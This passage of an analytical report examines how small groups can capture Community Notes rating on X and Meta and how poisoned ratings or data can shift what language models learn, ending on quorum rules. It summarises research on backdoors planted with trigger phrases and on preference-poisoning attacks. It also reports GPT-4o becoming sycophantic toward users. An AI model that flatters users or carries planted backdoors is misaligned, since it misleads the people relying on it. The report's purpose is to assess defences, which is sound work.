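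The share then rose quickly. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's engineers later disclosed that X itself ran the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones in June. They count 32 AI accounts that had ever published a note for rating, 19 of which were still active. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that in September the Community Writer's six accounts wrote 55% of visible notes and more than 90% of all AI-written ones.

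Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X, argue that users still have the final say, because AI changes only how notes get written. Ratings also limit how many notes an AI account can submit. The limit is 50 a day if the share of its notes that raters approve exceeds the share they reject by 10 percentage points, and 500 a day if the gap is 20 points. X also trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had previously found helpful. A small group of raters could therefore influence what AI writes next as well as which notes appear.

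DiResta, who studies election rumours, objects that the programme was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and that X has regained much of that power by writing the notes itself. Raters can only approve or reject notes that already exist. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no human-written proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. It could also mean that fewer people were willing to write notes.

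### How bridging works

A volunteer can rate a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Every hour, X's software fits one formula to all the ratings it has:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of the rater.
- i_n is the helpfulness of the note.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single positive or negative number.

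The software infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without data on anyone's politics. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive, so the formula predicts a high rating and gives the note less credit for receiving one. To appear, a note needs a credit score (i_n) of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint (f_n) between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

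Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. A note is rated helpful by 1,000 raters at +1 and unhelpful by 10 raters at −1. The formula fits both groups exactly when i_n + f_n = 0.8 and i_n − f_n = −0.2, which gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. The note therefore fails both tests, although 99% of its raters rated it helpful. Another million supporters at +1 would not change this. A note that 80% of each side finds helpful has an i_n of 0.6 and an f_n of zero, so it passes.

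The example leaves out an adjustment that matters when ratings are few. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the software in effect starts each note with about nine imaginary ratings that add nothing to its score. If a note has k real ratings and would score r with unlimited ones, its actual score is about

i_n = r × k/(k + 9)

The note that 80% of both sides liked has an r of 0.6, so it needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that everyone liked would have an r of 0.8 and need only nine. Requiring this many ratings prevents three or four people from getting a note published on their own, but it also keeps good notes hidden when few people rate them.

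X also discards a volunteer's ratings unless at least two-thirds of them match the status that the software gives the notes.

### Why a note is easier to hide than to publish

Bridging makes it hard for a one-sided bloc to publish a note, but it can make hiding one much easier. Suppose a note has 1,000 ratings from the first side, 90% of them helpful, and 10 from the second side, half of them helpful. Leaving out the imaginary ratings, its i_n is 0.5, so it appears. If seven more people from the second side rate it unhelpful, that side's approval falls from 50% to 29%, i_n drops just below 0.40, and the note disappears. Under simple majority rule, a bloc would have needed more than 800 unhelpful ratings to outweigh the 905 helpful ones. The number needed here depends on participation on the less active side, which had only 10 honest ratings.

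Laprevotte estimated the effect on real notes by adding coordinated ratings to a partial copy of X's scoring software. The table shows how often a group of accounts with an established rating history changed the result, out of 10,000 notes of each kind.

| Accounts in the group | Visible notes hidden | Undecided notes published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
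| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

One account could hide so many notes because most of them had only just qualified. In a version of the same copy, the median note X had published scored 0.416, barely above the threshold. However, the copy reproduced only about 60% of the publication decisions of X's main scoring model and left out several of X's filters. The figures are therefore less reliable as estimates of how many accounts it would take on the live site than as evidence that hiding notes is easier than publishing them.

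X's own team has examined the opposite attack. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold in the core formula. X says it has since added protections. Its other safeguards include looking for groups that rate the same notes together and briefly holding back promising notes to collect more ratings.

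Hiding a note temporarily can also work. Notes appear on average 26 hours after the post they correct, and Laprevotte cites studies in which about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by then. A bloc that delays a note by another day has achieved most of its aim, even if honest raters later outvote it.

Laprevotte proposes to publish a note when the ratings behind it are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X has already published. The evidence must also be strong enough to survive one more hostile rating. Adding this rule to X's existing system would have increased the number of published notes by 39% between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have reduced the share of notes that a single established account could hide from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share of undecided notes that five accounts could publish from 4.0% to 17.7%. Safety and liveness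 conflict here again, because a rule that helps honest raters publish a note also helps a bloc do so.

### A simulated breakdown

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data, because nobody can be sure which real notes deserve to appear. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint. They then had 10,750 raters submit about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X, and compared the software's decisions with the true values.

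Missing ratings caused errors before anyone misbehaved. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the software hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With participation as patchy as on X, it hid roughly 40% or more. (The notes in the second test also varied more in quality, so low participation may not explain the whole difference.)

The researchers then added bad raters, who rated poor notes honestly but marked down good ones. When these raters acted independently and always marked down good notes, the system broke down once they made up about 12% of all raters, publishing only unhelpful notes. When they marked down good notes only about 70% of the time, the system broke down once they made up more than 20%.

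A coordinated bloc that marked down only one side's good notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them. The share of that side's notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were largely unaffected. The bloc could be smaller when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. In the worst combination, 5% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes that deserved to appear.

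X's filter for unreliable raters fails in these cases because it judges raters by whether they agree with the verdicts on notes. While bad raters are rare, most good notes still appear, so someone who rates them all down disagrees with the verdicts and loses influence. Once there are enough bad raters to change the verdicts, their ratings match the outcome, and the honest raters who supported those notes look unreliable. In simulations where the bad raters formed a bloc, most of the raters the filter removed were honest. Turning the filter off made little difference to the results.

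The 12% figure is a share of all raters. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.3 million people have rated at least one note, so 12% would be 156,000 people. However, Truong and colleagues chose their bad raters at random, and real participation is very uneven. The most active 20% of raters supply about 80% of ratings, so if a group's share of ratings is what matters, about 39,000 people from that active fifth could supply 12% of them. That would still be a huge conspiracy. A bloc of ordinary size could not break the whole system, but it might control a few notes that it cares about.

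Some of the simulation's other assumptions make the attackers too strong. The bad raters always knew which notes deserved to appear, whereas real partisans would waste effort on notes that were going to fail. The simulation also included only X's core formula and its filter, without the newer safeguards. But many real notes are easier to sway than the simulated ones because they have far fewer ratings. The simulated notes had at least five ratings each and an average of 92.

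Evidence from X suggests that published notes have not suffered anything like the simulated collapse. X sometimes shows notes to users at random instead of letting them choose what to rate. Laprevotte found that when these users rated published notes as either helpful or unhelpful, they chose helpful about 91% of the time. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of a sample of published notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Neither finding is much evidence about good notes that were never published, and a hostile bloc would most likely do damage by keeping good notes from appearing.

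To measure the influence of small groups, Nudo and colleagues ran X's code on the public record of real ratings up to December 2025, with and without the most active raters. Without the ten most active, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (3%) lost their helpful status. The most active tenth of raters were also more polarised than the rest, judging by whose posts they defended. The result shows how much depends on a few people's work, but it is not evidence that they manipulated anything, because a note with just enough ratings can lose its status when any one of its honest supporters is removed.

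### Notes that run out of raters

Most notes never get a verdict. X labels them "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors to the programme can see them. According to DiResta, 88% of notes have this label, a share that has hardly changed in three years.

Undecided notes include both those that few people rated and those that people disagreed about. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten, so they could not have appeared even if every rater had agreed. The other 46% had at least ten ratings but lacked strong enough support from both sides.

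Laprevotte identified about 530,000 undecided notes that met the other main conditions for publication in the copied software. A third of them had ratings so favourable that more ratings like them would have been enough for publication. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from qualified volunteers after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

Authors have less reason to continue when their notes stay hidden. Laprevotte cites research in which people whose first note was shown were far more likely to write another. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of new authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. The proportion of notes that X published also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Indicator reports that between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least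 one note each month in 2024, and that the number mostly declined in 2025. The top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024.

This can reduce the number of raters as well as the number of notes. X admits human volunteers as raters first and lets them write only after they have rated reliably, so when an author leaves, X may also lose an experienced rater. Later notes then receive fewer ratings, more of them stay hidden, and more authors have reason to leave. This argument is weakest in assuming that authors who leave also stop rating. The retention figures cover only authors, and someone who gives up writing may go on rating, which takes much less effort.

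AI writers could slow the decline or speed it up. They use volunteers' time more efficiently than human writers do. R Street Institute calculated that raters gave 304 ratings for each AI note published, compared with 908 for each human one. X's team thinks that volunteers who see their ratings lead to a published note may be more willing to stay. The number of notes published each day grew by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers, and the share of notes left undecided stayed about the same, so the extra notes do not seem to have overwhelmed the raters so far.

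AI adds notes without adding people to rate them. Among posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time, which may discourage people from writing their own. To save ratings, the program deletes its own notes that seem likely to fail. It usually waits for five ratings, but it can act on three or four if the early signs are bad enough. The first few raters may therefore get a note deleted before anyone else can disagree.

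### Coordination on X

The clearest reported case of a bloc comes from the 2024 British general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote their own notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

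An unusually high proportion of the notes the five accounts opposed lost their helpful status. A group of the same size hid two-thirds of notes in Laprevotte's test. But other people rated the same notes, and corrections to politicians' posts are likely to be contested during an election, so the five may not have caused all of the losses. Some of their objections were correct, and some of their attempts failed. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts or whether they belonged to five different people. Neither X nor the Conservative or Labour parties replied to its questions.

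In February 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, made a similar complaint about the whole system, saying that Community Notes were "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025).

A note can also fail without any known coordination. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. One post drew 4.6 million views. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote notes to correct the claim, but raters could not agree on any of them. DiResta (2026) adds in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials had all disputed the allegations. AI-written notes also failed.

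If most raters on one side sincerely believe a false claim, they can block the correction without coordinating, because bridging requires support from both sides. This would count as capture only if the raters who blocked the notes were a small group and most eligible raters wanted a correction to appear. The public ratings show only what participating volunteers thought, so the opinions of other eligible raters are unknown. Either way, an AI writer's accurate notes are less likely to be shown when the subject is divisive, so a program that specialises in elections may be allowed fewer notes a day than one that identifies old photographs.

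### Meta's version

Meta began testing its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States in March 2025, using X's algorithm as a starting point. It ended its American partnership with professional fact-checkers the same year. According to early Meta figures cited by Truong and colleagues, about 70,000 contributors had written around 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 6% of them, or roughly 900 across the three networks.

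In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, assessed the company's plans to expand the programme. According to Laprevotte, the Board concluded that the system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries. On 9 September, Meta announced that it would expand the programme to sixteen countries in Latin America.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a corrective note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. Meta replied that its notes now label twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did, and that its system is newer than X's. The 3.0% figure and Meta's daily count can both be true if Meta's volunteers choose different posts from those that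 professionals check. The low figure could also reflect too few proposed notes, too few ratings or disagreement among raters.

Only Meta could tell if a few accounts were hiding notes on Instagram, because it does not publish the ratings or the code behind its decisions. On X, anyone can download the ratings and rerun the scoring, as Nudo and colleagues did.

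## Can a few users or paid raters change what a model learns?

Ratings of a Community Note mainly decide whether that note appears. When a company trains a chatbot on ratings, those ratings also affect its answers to questions the raters never saw. If a few users approve of a wrong answer about one medicine, the chatbot may become more likely to give wrong answers about similar medicines.

### How training differs from a vote

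A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training on preference data changes them a little at a time, so that answers people preferred become more likely. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly from pairs of answers. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give the formula for a simplified model. Each pair pushes the parameters by

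β × (1 − p) × v

where v is a list of numbers describing how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one, p is the model's current estimate of the chance that a rater would make that choice, and β sets the strength of the push. The push shrinks as the model comes to agree with the rater.

Honest ratings may not cancel dishonest ones one for one, as opposing votes do. Ratings of poems push the model's parameters in a different direction from ratings of tax advice, so a thousand honest ratings of poems may do almost nothing to undo ten dishonest ratings of tax advice.

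Suppose 100 dishonest raters and 20 honest ones compare the same two answers about tax. If p is the model's probability of favouring the dishonest answer, the dishonest ratings push p up with a total strength of 100 × (1 − p), and the honest ones push it down with a strength of 20 × p. The two balance when p is 83%, so the model ends up strongly favouring the dishonest answer. Another 10,000 honest ratings on unrelated subjects would not change this, because protecting an answer requires high participation on that particular item.

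In real models, subjects overlap, so a change in one can spread to another. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preferences affect a trained model less directly and less predictably than numerical scores do. This makes attacks harder to plan, but it also makes it harder for a company to foresee what a batch of ratings will do.

### An attack by ordinary users

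Poisoning is the use of malicious training data to change a model's behaviour. Most early studies of it assumed that the attacker could edit the data directly. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes one of these studies, in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tampered with human feedback so that a particular word made a model misbehave.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with only the powers of an ordinary user, who can ask questions and rate the replies but cannot write a reply or edit the training data directly. The company then trains the model on these ratings together with everyone else's.

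Most of their tests used 2,000 examples, of which 200 were malicious. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-generated ratings that stood in for honest users' feedback. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small model with 7 billion parameters, mostly with KTO, which learns from separate likes and dislikes instead of comparisons between pairs of responses. The table shows how often the trained model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

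| Attacker's aim | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | almost no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | almost no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

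Adding honest data gave little protection. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated ones. Their ordinary data probably contained few ratings that contradicted the false claims, which helped the attacker. On a popular chatbot, many honest people would rate answers about share prices but few would rate answers about Finnish inheritance law, so an attack on the legal answers would meet fewer honest ratings that counter it.

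A hundred malicious ratings could also make up a large share of the feedback on a small service. The developers studied at Google gave only about 200 ratings in two months, so another 100 would have been a third of the total.

The multiple-choice results overstate the danger for most users. In those tests the model had to choose between a true statement and a false one, whereas people usually ask a chatbot open questions. When the researchers asked open questions, the model went back to what it had learned before the attack, even when 40% of the examples were malicious. It repeated the attacker's claims only in a preliminary test in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, and it did so in 16% of its answers.

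Insecure code was the exception. The model could already write it, so training only had to make it do so more often. Feedback may therefore be better at shifting a model between existing habits than at giving it new beliefs. A bloc would find it easier to make a chatbot more flattering or less careful than to make it treat an imaginary animal as real.

The effect was much smaller under DPO (11%) than under KTO (51%), although Hillel and colleagues describe the two as comparable. They tested only two small models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the experiment left out.

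### Later tests with preference pairs

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment that used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train two models on preference pairs, 10% of which favoured a negative view of AI. After training, both models ranked the attacker's answer above the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. But when asked new questions about AI, one expressed the negative view in only 30% of its answers and the other in 7%, up from 1% each.

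The paper suggests that DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another without necessarily making it likely. The attacker's answer can become more likely than the rejected one while a third answer remains more likely than both. In the experiment, the attacker controlled the answers as well as the preferences, so an ordinary user would probably achieve less.

However, *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a strong attack under DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. With 8% of the data poisoned, the attack remained effective through five passes over the training data. DPO alone is therefore not a dependable defence, and training longer on the same data does not reliably remove the attacker's influence.

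### Does more honest data help?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. They planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. 250 documents were enough in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

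The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training stage in which a model learns from example answers. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made a model obey harmful requests.

This resembles the result for 100 malicious ratings among 10,000, but the attacks are different. Souly and colleagues let the attacker write whole documents around a phrase that honest authors would never use, so no clean text could contradict the link between that phrase and the gibberish. A user who rates answers cannot write them, and usually wants to change replies to ordinary questions, which honest people also rate. The finding therefore doesn't show that 250 thumbs-up could corrupt any chatbot.

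Companies also train models after pretraining, which can weaken what the models learned earlier. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether any would survive a company's full safety training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, models with about 700 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of a bias planted in their pretraining data, while a much smaller model kept about 40%. Preference training usually comes near the end, so less training follows that could undo a successful attack on it.

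A fixed number of malicious examples is not always enough for an attack to succeed. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the success of a different fine-tuning attack depended on the malicious share of the data, not the number of malicious examples.

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model, which was instructed to speak German. Every list answered a request from a user with the same name. The trained model never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it replied in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name.

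The researchers think the first set of examples did not show the model whether the name or the task caused the unusual pattern, while the ordinary lists showed that the task alone did not cause it. Clean data on unrelated tasks instead weakened the effect, but did not fully remove it. These experiments used example answers, not ratings, and the effect needs a trigger. The results are still a reason not to judge a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone, because it may become harmful only when mixed with honest data.

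### What one paid rater can influence

Pools of paid raters were once very small. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. If they had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the judgements.

The pools are now much larger. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has "thousands and thousands" of contractors improving its models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agencies manage more than 10,000. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that data annotation, which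 covers much more than rating chatbots, provided 200,000 earning opportunities in the United States in 2024.

A few paid raters can supply all the judgements on a subject, because companies divide the work by project and by skill. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI firms now pay lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade answers. If a company hires three Finnish lawyers to judge answers about Finnish law and they split the work equally, each supplies a third of the judgements on that subject, however many people work on other projects. If 10,000 raters shared all the work equally, each would supply only 0.01% of the judgements.

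凤凰网 describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what a good answer should contain. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Someone who writes one of these lists can have more influence than someone who compares two answers, because the company can use the list to grade every answer the model gives to that question. A biased item would have to get past the reviewers, but they may know less about the subject than the person who wrote it.

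Keeping the customer's identity secret makes some attacks harder. Managers on the Mercor project called the customer only "the client", so workers did not know whose model they were training. A contractor hired by a rival to damage one company's chatbot might never find out whether the work reached it. Secrecy does not stop someone who wants to promote a political view in any model they can reach. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate a contractor workforce, and that researchers have studied this less than attacks through the web.

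Outsiders can rarely calculate one rater's influence, because they do not know how a company combines its raters' judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers choose, check and combine these judgements in very different ways, and often explain their choices only partly or not at all.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make a model trained with one existing method almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest raters there are. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The method gives the exaggerated preference full weight and selects a model that the rater likes and everyone else dislikes.

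This attack works only if a rater can control how strong their preference appears, which they can do by choosing one kind of answer more or less consistently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters can change only which answer they favour, standard RLHF approaches a rule under which nobody gains by lying. The danger from one rater therefore depends on both how a company collects preferences and how many people it hires.

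### Flattery without an attacker

Honest users can distort a model too. The clearest case is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, so adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could change the balance between them.

Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the company's main measure and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, and the model learns to flatter even though every user rated honestly and none changed their mind.

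OpenAI's checks before release did not correct the problem. The company tested the update on a small number of users and judged the trial partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the training. A preference for agreeable answers would have affected both the training and the trial. According to OpenAI, the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch.

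In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI published no test of each change alone. Nor is the episode clearly a case of capture, since the users in the trial liked the model and nobody asked a representative group whether it did too. Limiting how much feedback each user could give or checking for fake accounts would not have helped, because the feedback was probably sincere.

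### What the defences can do

A company can limit each person's influence on a model. If it accepted at most five ratings per account on each subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100 malicious ratings on one subject. The limit would rarely affect ordinary users, who seldom rate anything. But it would not stop a group of real people from coordinating their ratings, which is also a problem on model-ranking websites.

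Another option is to average each person's judgements first and then combine those averages, so that people who submit many judgements do not dominate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses annotators' judgements this way. In that dataset, the method changed the result in each category by less than one point, which suggests that the most active annotators were not skewing the averages much.

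Taking the median can limit the influence of exaggeration as well as volume. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains why. If five people rate an answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, both the average and the median are 6. If the person who chose 8 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 6.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to training by estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median for each feature of an answer. Their method only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It also needs many varied judgements from each rater, so it could suit paid raters who judge hundreds of pairs, but not users who click a button once a month.

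Fully protecting against lying raters can make a model much worse. The researchers proved that with k raters, any method that never rewards a lie can, in the worst case, produce a model k times worse than the best possible one. With ten raters, that worst case is a tenth of the possible average benefit. Such a method must in effect either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, so it may have to ignore most of what people want. The median method avoids this result because it relies on extra assumptions about the available choices.

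A simpler safeguard is cross-checking, where several raters judge the same pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, three to five annotators judged each pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Suppose honest raters pick the better answer 70% of the time, and one dishonest rater always picks the worse one. If the dishonest rater judges a pair alone, the worse answer always wins. If two honest raters also judge it, the worse answer wins a majority 51% of the time, compared with 22% when all three raters are honest. With four honest raters and one dishonest one, it wins 35% of the time, compared with 16% when all five are honest. Cross-checking helps most when honest raters usually agree.

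Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* examines another dataset of 10,000 response pairs, in which annotators had conflicting preferences on about 39%. A company that discarded every disputed pair would remove honest differences of taste along with attacks.

Robust training tries to limit the damage without identifying the attacker. Yang and colleagues calculate how far each pair would move the model if someone reversed its label, then remove the K pairs with the largest possible effect, where K is the greatest number of labels they think an attacker could have reversed. If N pairs existed at the start, K reversed labels among those that remain can shift the average push by at most

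K × δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest effect that any remaining pair could have. The full guarantee adds a second term for the error caused by removing honest data. A milder version keeps the influential pairs but gives them less weight.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 preference pairs after reversing 30% of the labels. They measured how far each model's answers were from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means the answers are identical. When the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the milder version cut it to 0.064. When the attack aimed at a particular outcome, removal reduced the distance by only about 9% beyond what an existing technique achieved.

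In tests on three datasets, the defence sometimes did more harm than the smaller attacks, because it changed or removed honest data. An organiser must also guess K, losing the guarantee if the guess is too low and wasting honest work if it is too high. The guarantee covers reversed labels in a simplified model, so it does not directly cover a user who adds new malicious ratings to a commercial chatbot. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a related method that handled noisy labels better than ordinary DPO, but random mistakes are easier to resist than deliberate ones.

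For some tasks, such as writing code, a company can train a model without ratings by running the code and rewarding whatever works. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses no outside preference labels, so nobody can poison them. *Backdoors in RLVR* shows that attackers can still plant a backdoor through other training data. The method also requires answers that software can check, and software has no test for whether advice to a grieving person is kind.

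Inspecting the data is not enough either. *Phantom Transfer* tested 11 filters and other data defences, and none reliably stopped the attack, even when the filter was given information about how the attack worked. Draganov and colleagues recommend also tracking where data came from and testing the finished model. Such tests sometimes detected their attack but worked less well when a trigger hid it.

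### Why keep user feedback?

Ignoring users would be the safest response to malicious ratings, but a company would then lose information that it cannot easily replace. In a September 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked AI models to improve answers that had drawn complaints in 1,000 real conversations. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% when it was shown the complaint. Showing the complaint to a small model raised its rate from 26% to 53%.

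An AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, but its judgments of the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. The researchers therefore inserted known errors into 2,000 answers, and the AI's judgments of these answers matched human ones much better. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. However, this feedback was artificial, and some of it included exact instructions for fixing the error.

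The study also gives a reason not to replace users with AI judges. In some real conversations where only the version written with the user's feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the large model was a worse judge of problems it could not fix without help. A company that relied on such a judge could miss the faults that users are best placed to notice.

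Liu and colleagues, however, found that training a model towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints could make it worse. Using the content of complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Part of the disagreement may come from the judges. In one of their tests, a reward model preferred the answer written with the help of a complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% when it could not. Even at 48%, that answer did no better than one written from scratch, so whether the judge can see the complaint does not explain everything.

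The two studies are easier to reconcile if companies treat feedback as a report of a possible fault instead of a vote to count. A reviewer can check a complaint that an answer cites a repealed law, but has little to check in a thumbs-up. An attacker can still submit false complaints, and each one takes time to investigate, but a hundred copies of the same false complaint should carry no more weight than one. Low participation also does less harm, because a single accurate complaint about Finnish inheritance law can reveal an error that nobody else has rated, if someone at the company knows enough Finnish law to confirm it.

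## Do quorum rules prevent capture?

Organisers who worry that a handful of people will decide a vote often set a quorum. A participation quorum is a minimum number of votes of any kind, without which the vote is void. Italy has one for referendums that repeal laws. An approval quorum is a minimum number of votes in favour, without which the proposal fails. Compound, for example, requires 400,000 votes in favour.

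### The same vote under each quorum

In the earlier electorate of a million people, 20,000 honest voters support a proposal and 30,000 oppose it. With no quorum, a bloc needs just over 10,000 extra votes to pass the proposal. Suppose the organiser sets a quorum of 10%, or 100,000 votes.

Under a participation quorum of 100,000 votes, the 50,000 honest votes fill half the quorum. A bloc that adds 50,000 votes in favour fills the rest and wins by 70,000 to 30,000. If the 30,000 opponents stay at home, the bloc needs 80,000 votes to reach the quorum, so voting against the proposal helps it pass. Under an approval quorum, only votes in favour count towards the 100,000, so the bloc needs 80,000 whether or not the opponents vote.

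| Rule | Bloc needs if opponents vote | Bloc needs if they stay home | Can 50,000 honest voters pass a proposal alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | just over 10,000 | none | yes |
| 10% participation quorum | 50,000 | 80,000 | no |
| 10% approval quorum | 80,000 | 80,000 | no |

Under either quorum, an attack must be at least five times larger to succeed, but both quorums also block honest change at normal turnout. A proposal would fail even if all 50,000 honest voters supported it, so a bloc that preferred the status quo could keep it without voting. Virtual votes for the status quo, unlike a quorum, let a proposal pass at low turnout if its lead is large enough.

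A participation quorum also protects less as honest turnout approaches it. At 9% honest turnout with the same split of opinion, 36,000 people vote in favour and 54,000 against. The bloc needs just over 18,000 votes to win a majority, and those votes also bring the total above 100,000. Under the approval quorum, the bloc would still need 64,000 votes.

### The no-show problem

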